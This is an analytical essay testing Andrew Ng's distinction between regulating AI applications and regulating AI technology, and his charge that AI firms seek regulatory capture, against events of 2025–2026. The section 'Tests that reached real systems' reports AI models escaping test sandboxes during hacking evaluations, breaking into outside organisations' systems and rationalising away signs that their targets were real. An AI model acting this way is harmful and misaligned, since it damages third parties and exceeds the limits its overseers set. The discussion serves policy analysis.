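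The American laws are less secure. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order calling for one "minimally burdensome" national standard, and the following month the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress has not done so. California may well go further. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports new proposals there for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

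### Preemption and discrimination

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law that would override state limits on AI development. Ng endorsed the proposal in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), noting with approval that states would keep their zoning powers, their general consumer-protection laws and control over their own use of AI. In the same letter he called for limits on applications that harm people.

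These two positions conflict in at least one case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026), state lawmakers objected that the White House plan would stop them enforcing restrictions on discrimination as well as on safety. Colorado's law, which had not yet taken effect, was one of those the plan could block. The law firm Pillsbury reports that by June the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit against the Colorado law by Elon Musk's company xAI. Ng had told the Senate in 2023 that underwriting software should not discriminate. Under preemption, a state could still use its ordinary civil-rights law against a lender whose software discriminated, but it might lose the power to make the lender check for discrimination beforehand. If Ng wants rules on applications, he needs Congress to pass some along with preemption, because preemption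 alone will leave fewer of them.

### The June order on frontier models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It tells agencies to strengthen their own defences and set up a clearinghouse with industry for finding and fixing software flaws. It also tells them to design a voluntary scheme for frontier models. Officials will measure models' hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency will decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in the scheme authorises compulsory licensing.

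An earlier draft of the executive order had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Writing in The Batch that week, Ng considered the result a close call but "a reasonable compromise". Mythos, an Anthropic model that was much better than its predecessors at finding vulnerabilities in code, had prompted the order. Ng thought it would make software safer over the long term, since defenders can patch the flaws it finds. In the meantime, he saw "a legitimate risk" that attackers would find flaws in systems whose owners could not afford to look for them.

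In 2023 Ng told the Senate that if vulnerabilities become easier to find, "the advantage lies with the defender". In the same statement he described a nation state using advanced AI against a regional bank that could not match it, and called that a realistic risk. He wanted the government to spread good security practice and the country to invest in AI-enabled defences, and much of the 2026 order does that. The main change since 2023 was the arrival of a model that made the danger immediate, rather than a shift in Ng's views.

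The scheme for frontier models is harder to fit into his principle. It applies before release, and the government selects models by their capabilities, regardless of their intended use, so in Ng's terms it is oversight of technology. He can support it without contradiction because it is voluntary, and his objection in 2023 was to burdensome requirements. But he supports it because attackers might use a model before defenders have patched their systems, and that reason applies just as much to a company that refuses to take part. He has therefore made an exception, and the same reason would support a compulsory scheme if the burden were judged worth it. Ng is wary of that judgement, and warns in the same letter that a real risk gives lobbyists a stronger argument and that no regulation is often better than too much.

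The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in late June that the voluntary scheme had become a licensing regime in practice, because the government had forced one frontier model off the market and persuaded OpenAI to limit another to a few US companies.

The first of these was Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. The Commerce Department put export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so foreign nationals needed a licence to use them, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. In response, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone. The order's clause on licensing did not protect Anthropic, because the department used its existing export powers.

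In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Ng (2026) opposed the controls. He did not think Anthropic had built anything like a bomb, and he predicted that other countries would invest in alternatives such as open-source models after seeing how quickly they could lose access. The controls were the clearest example yet of the technology-level rules he had warned against, because they cut off foreign hospitals and foreign hackers from the same model on the same day. He did accept some limits built into Fable 5 itself, and thought Anthropic's restrictions on hacking and bioweapons were "well justified on safety grounds".

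### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of outside organisations during hacking exercises, and the company later found a fourth. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and they attacked real targets while trying to finish the exercise.

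Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mostly on faulty test setups, but by September it was more critical of the models. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models tended to explain away evidence that their environment was real and were willing to do harm to complete a task. In a simulated repeat of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

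Ng's 2023 definition counts a system as technology while it is still being tested and no end user can reach it. Two of the four models, an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, clearly meet this definition. The other two, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, became products, but Anthropic says all four incidents occurred in the kind of test it regularly runs before release. It also ran the models without the protections it gives customers. Whatever the exact dates, nobody had bought or rented the systems that did the damage.

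Rules for AI products would therefore not have applied. Anthropic reports that the filters it ships with Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely, which supports the case for safeguards on the product. But the testers leave such filters off to see what the model can do without them.

Ng could reply that testing a model is one way of using it. A company that sets a model to break into computers is using it for a purpose, and the law already covers people who break into computers. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to do so. A company that tests carelessly can also be sued for negligence.

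This reply is correct but incomplete, because each kind of law has a gap. The main federal computer-crime statute mostly punishes people who act intentionally or knowingly, and a company that believes its test is sealed off neither intends an intrusion nor knows of one. Negligence law fits better, but somebody has to sue. When Anthropic published its first report, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If Anthropic had kept quiet, they might never have known they had a claim.

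A duty to report such incidents would fill that gap, and it would have to apply to developers before they release anything. Current laws are weak on this. SB 53 as passed requires a report on loss of control only if somebody is killed or injured. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, so lawyers could argue over whether a test that accidentally reached the real world falls under that exception. The Act's exemption ends at almost the same point as Ng's definition of technology.

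If Ng treated testing as an application, he could accept a reporting duty and a rule that hacking tests must be properly isolated. But he would have to give up part of his 2023 definition, and he would lose a simple reason for rejecting laws like SB 1047, which also regulated how developers tested and secured their models. The incidents do not justify everything in such laws. Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four cases, but a power to block a model's release would not have, because the harm occurred during testing.

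OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for more than a reporting duty. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In October, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*).

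### Frontier models below the threshold

Ng had said since 2023 that a model's size was a poor measure of its danger. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published figures that support him. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world. Vladimir Nesov points out in an online discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded that amount.

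SB 53 requires a published report only for new models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could release one of the best models in the world without publishing a report on it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the threshold kept the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He says better algorithms account for much of the recent progress, and that policy should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

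Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, objects that this is about a hundredth of what leading models use and would burden smaller developers, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. Kaplan's figures suggest that many leading models use less than 100 times the proposed threshold. But Sacks has a point about smaller developers, because Heim and Koessler's estimates put the cost of 10^25 operations at roughly $3.5 million in 2026, which plenty of start-ups can afford. Anthropic's proposal would spare most of these start-ups because it applies only to large developers.

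Ng's criticism of compute thresholds has therefore held up well, but it does not show that rules should target applications rather than technology. If computation is a bad measure of what a model can do, a legislature can measure the ability directly, as the June order does for hacking, but only after the model exists.

Kaplan was discussing another measure, pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed. It scores how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss captures gains from better algorithms, which a count of operations misses. But it leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards to do things such as write code, so two models with the same loss could differ a great deal in how well they hack.

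A third option is to regulate the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes placing duties on developers that meet certain criteria, such as spending more than a set amount a year on AI research and development. The duties would cover a developer's work as a whole. Such a law would cover Anthropic's internal research model even if Anthropic never released it, and however little computation it took. SB 53 partly takes this approach by using a revenue threshold, but it applies only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

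A high spending threshold would address Ng's concern for start-ups better than any compute threshold, because better algorithms would not push a small company over it. But it would still impose duties on developers before any application existed. It could also miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, and the efficiency gains Kaplan describes make such a company more likely every year.

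## The charge of regulatory capture, 2023 to 2026

Ng also distrusts the companies that ask for rules on models. He says large AI companies exaggerate the danger of AI so that governments will require licences or burdensome reports. These companies could afford to comply, but start-ups and people who give their models away could not. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry or part of it shapes the rules for its own benefit.

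The charge combines two claims, that the companies would gain from such rules and that they spread fear in order to get them. Both could be true and the danger still real, although people who accept them often conclude that it is not. A company that makes fire sprinklers would gain from a law requiring them, and it might exaggerate the risk of fire to get one, but fires would still be a real danger. If a company would warn of danger whether or not there was any, its warning is not evidence of either danger or safety, and a legislator should ignore it and look at the other evidence.

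### Accusations and replies in 2023

Ng made the charge in an interview with the Australian Financial Review at the end of October 2023. He said some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source and were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes him as saying this fear had become "a weapon for lobbyists". SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quotes him calling licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea".

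Ng did not name the companies, but Yann LeCun named their leaders that same week. In a post on X quoted by Futurism, he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He feared that regulators would wipe out open-source AI and leave control to a few companies on the US West Coast and in China.

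LeCun preferred to rely on creativity, democracy, market forces and "product regulations". According to The Decoder's *What is the real risk of AI moving forward*, he objected to regulating research and development because he thought it implied that the people doing that work were incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil. His distinction between research and products is close to Ng's between technology and applications.

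Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He listed three kinds of risk in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*: present harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse of general-purpose systems by bad actors, and eventual loss of control over much more capable systems. He wanted governments to start working on loss of control well before it became urgent. His denial is weak evidence, since an executive who was seeking regulatory capture would also deny it.

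Geoffrey Hinton's reply was more awkward for Ng. Hinton had left Google earlier that year, and he wrote that he had done so to speak freely about the threat, a data point that "does not fit this conspiracy theory". His departure shows that at least one prominent person was warning about extinction without a large company's interests to protect, though it does not show that he is right.

LeCun told Hinton that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research. Economists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after American bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers for profit. LeCun's charge is more plausible than Ng's, but it supports Ng's case less. If scientists with nothing to sell sincerely believe in the danger, exposing the companies' motives does not answer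 the scientists' arguments.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, was among those who argued instead that talk of extinction helped large companies by distracting people from copyright theft and job losses. If she is right, fear of extinction leads to weaker rules on today's products, whereas Ng expects it to lead to stricter rules on models.

In his Senate statement that December, Ng conceded that some people who voice these fears are sincere. But he said large companies wanted to "pull up the ladder" behind them, non-profits could raise money to fight "phantoms", and individuals could earn speaking fees. These incentives exist, but famous scientists who say the fears are overblown can also earn speaking fees.

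### What the companies lobbied for

Lobbying is better evidence of a company's intentions than its executives' public remarks. Ng's best example is from May 2023, when Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Altman added that the rules should not hold back small companies or open-source developers.

Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman, thought Altman was at least partly sincere. But Marcus (2023), in *Controlling AI*, also argued that this did not matter much, because other companies would have their own plans and governments would write the rules. Marcus wanted strict regulation, including an approval process for AI deployed on a large scale, but he still feared rules that would "entrench the incumbents, whilst doing too little for humanity".

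OpenAI had asked for something different in private. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had told EU officials the previous year that GPT-3, then its leading language model, was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. This is almost exactly Ng's argument, and OpenAI was one of the companies he suspected of wanting the opposite.

California's SB 1047 was a better test of the charge, because it would have burdened open-weight developers most. A company that wanted to handicap them should have welcomed it. OpenAI opposed the bill and said the federal government should handle such risks. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Meta had more to lose because it published its models' weights. Anthropic asked for changes that would weaken the bill. After Senator Wiener made many of them, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed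 its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training large models, supported the bill.

OpenAI's and Google's opposition is hard to reconcile with a plan to hurt competitors through tough rules. Ng could reply that they wanted a federal licence they could help design, rather than a state law written by others. That is possible, but if supporting a law and opposing one both count as evidence of capture, neither does much to support the charge. He would need other evidence, such as internal documents.

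Even some opponents of central regulation doubt this part of Ng's case. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a single government regulator for AI, but notes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. It describes a greater risk from professions that AI threatens, such as law, medicine and teaching, which might use an AI regulator to protect themselves.

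### Capture that weakens rules

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture more broadly than Ng does, as any policy against the public interest that results from industry influence. This includes the classic case, in which established companies use strict rules to keep newcomers out, as well as cases in which companies get rules weakened or stopped.

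In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews, lasting 40 to 60 minutes each, with experts from government, universities and advocacy groups. Most of the experts were in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewers asked what policies AI companies wanted and how they tried to get them.

Most of the experts worried about weak regulation or none. Companies using AI policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted it was happening. One said AI developers had not yet built successful businesses to protect. The other thought a training run costing a billion dollars was already enough of a barrier.

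Agenda-setting, which means influencing the problems and solutions that legislators discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other method. Companies warned, for example, that regulation would help China win an AI race. Three interviewees also said companies had pushed for the policy Ng prefers, with rules on individual uses of AI in place of rules on general-purpose models.

Small companies and open-weight developers lobby too. Two experts independently mentioned Mistral, a French start-up that releases open-weight models. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former senior French official, had lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would exempt Mistral from some requirements. Ng took France's side in the same dispute. This lobbying doesn't make Ng's policy wrong, but it would count against the policy under his test of motives.

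The study is limited because it collected opinions from a small group, partly chosen for convenience, and people outside the industry may worry more about weak rules than strict ones. Most participants did not think anyone had yet captured American AI policy. One former congressional staffer gave an explanation that supports Ng. The staffer said a large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends little and its competitors have to catch up.

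The two reasons for doubting Ng have also become weaker since 2024. The largest companies now have far more to protect. Anthropic's revenue, for example, had reached an annual rate of about $65 billion by August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Computing costs alone may not keep competitors out, since Kaplan's figures on training compute, combined with Heim and Koessler's cost estimates, suggest that the computing to train some frontier models cost well under $100 million.

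### Money and open models, 2025 to 2026

The best-known political spending on AI has mostly favoured light regulation. In August 2025 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who wanted strict AI laws. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Brockman also gave $26 million to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports President Trump. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic's gift is consistent with Ng's charge, but also with a sincere belief that AI is dangerous.

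In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, soon after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released one that rivalled the best American models. A ban would have removed cheap competition for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting open-weight models, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. McLauchlan (2026) notes that Anthropic was the only top North American lab that had not signed.

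Amodei then published his reasons. He also opposed a ban, which he called protectionist and ineffective, but he disputed the letter's claim that wide access to a model's abilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted limits on chip exports to China, measures to stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones, and stronger safety tests for all models, open or closed.

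Ng's theory predicts that a company selling closed models would welcome a ban on free ones, but all three companies opposed it. This is only modest evidence against the theory, since signing a letter is easy and Forlini found that every side had business reasons for its position. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Companies that build products on other people's models want cheap ones. OpenAI had recently had to work closely with the government before releasing a model, and it had reason to fear more intervention. Anthropic's proposed tests could also make open releases harder without banning any.

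The companies' own proposals that summer are better evidence for Ng. By mid-July Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all published plans for regulating frontier models, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, that could block a model's release. Hassabis proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee, starting with voluntary reviews. Altman wanted an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. Axios points out that these companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a certification process, which would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers.

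Hassabis's plan is the most exposed to capture, because the regulator would depend on the companies for funding. But all three men had a reason to want formal rules even without competitors. The government had intervened twice that summer, with little warning, to restrict or delay new models, and companies can plan for a known procedure more easily than for a sudden order.

### Sacks against Amodei

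In August, the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast co-hosted by David Sacks that several people he trusted had told him Amodei had predicted that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated his accusation that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily follow.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the laws it supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or applied only to the most capable models. He said AI does tend to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing. Open models only partly solve this, he said, since people still need computers to run them. He wanted rules that left room for open-weight models while dealing with their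 particular risks.

Sacks answered that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said developers would have to wait for approval of their models while China, which would not adopt the same limits, moved ahead. He thought frontier AI was too powerful to centralise, and he believed Amodei opposed distributing it because of that same power.

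The exemptions are a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to overload start-ups with paperwork, but a weaker answer to concerns about open models. A start-up with ten employees might be exempt and still suffer if the large developer of the free model it builds on stops publishing weights. Sacks is right that delays do harm, but a queue would slow Anthropic's own releases too, so his objection is stronger as an argument against the policy than as support for his accusation about motives.

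Kahn sides with Amodei and compares AI companies to restaurants. He writes that large chains probably find it easier to comply with food-safety rules, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison works for modest duties but less well for a power to block AI releases, since no city inspects each new dish before a restaurant may serve it.

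Dave Karpf, a media scholar, made almost the opposite complaint the following month. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei is sincere, but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic because they would require competitors to adopt tests and audits it already uses. One proposal would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Karpf expects them to apply for better-paid jobs at the companies they are checking. To prevent capture, he wants a stronger regulator, with the government enforcing the rules, whereas Sacks wants no regulator.

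### The charge in autumn 2026

Ng repeated the accusation on Bloomberg TV in September. He called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science" and said the industry was stoking them to gain publicity and shape regulation, as it had earlier in the boom. The latest wave of warnings had begun when a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Constantin reports that Coxon's post reached 150 million views and that later posts looked like imitation rather than a coordinated campaign. Coxon's resignation and public attack on the company fit poorly with Ng's claim that the industry was stoking the warnings for publicity.

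Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, started instead from the chance of an AI doomsday, which he put at 0%, and concluded that the AI leaders warning of one "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. But people can be sincerely wrong, so even if the technology were harmless, that would not prove the warnings were made in bad faith.

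LeCun now seems to think the people giving these warnings are sincere but wrong. In October he called Amodei "completely deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed effective altruism, a philosophical movement with many followers in AI safety, for "paranoia" inside the labs. Amodei denies being an adherent. LeCun also described the warnings as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". This explanation fits badly with Ng's and with what LeCun himself said in 2023, because it implies that the fear is sincere and that the warnings are a poor way to win publicity.

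LeCun had "zero concerns" about that summer's incidents, in which AI models broke out of tests and into outside companies' systems. He said the models did what their developers had asked, inside isolated environments that were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many labs do not understand basic cybersecurity. Anthropic's September assessment supports only part of this, since Anthropic also faulted the models for explaining away signs that their targets were real. If the labs are as careless as LeCun says, that is a reason to regulate how they test their models, though in 2023 he had opposed regulating research because doing so implied that researchers were incompetent or reckless.

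Hinton drew the opposite lesson when he and Ng shared a stage in Las Vegas in August. He cited the escapes as examples of AI systems "doing things people did not intend them to do" (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*). Hinton and LeCun disagree about what the incidents mean, but outsiders can investigate the incidents, which makes this debate more useful than one about Amodei's motives.

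### The critics' own interests

Ng's test of motives also applies to the critics, including Ng himself. His firm AI Fund invests in start-ups, and companies that build products on other people's models gain when those models are cheap and unregulated. He also joined Amazon's board in 2024, which his newsletter disclosed in *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance*. Amazon had by then invested $4 billion in Anthropic. If strict rules protected Anthropic from competition, Amazon's stake would become more valuable, so on this point Ng has been arguing against Amazon's interest. He had also made his full case before joining the board.

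LeCun worked for Meta when he made his 2023 accusations, and Meta had a commercial reason to defend open models. The Decoder suggests that Meta hoped to make its models a standard platform, as Google did with Android, and to earn money from services built on them. But it also points out that LeCun could have worked almost anywhere and may have started Meta's open strategy himself. His beliefs may therefore have come before Meta's commercial interest, and Amodei deserves the same benefit of the doubt.

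LeCun now runs AMI Labs, which builds "world models" for industry (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). These systems are meant to learn how the physical world works. In January he said that training large language models would never produce human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). His company's prospects depend partly on investors agreeing with him, and anyone who agrees will also worry less about what Anthropic and OpenAI are building.

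Huang's interest is the most obvious, because Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains or runs AI. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he argued at an event in Scotland in September that AI is a technology and that governments should regulate the products built with it. This is Ng's position, and it would leave Nvidia's largest customers free to train what they like. Huang also said developers should test their systems in sealed laboratories before release, as engineers test an aircraft engine. That is sound advice, but developers can be wrong about whether their laboratories are sealed, as OpenAI and Anthropic were.
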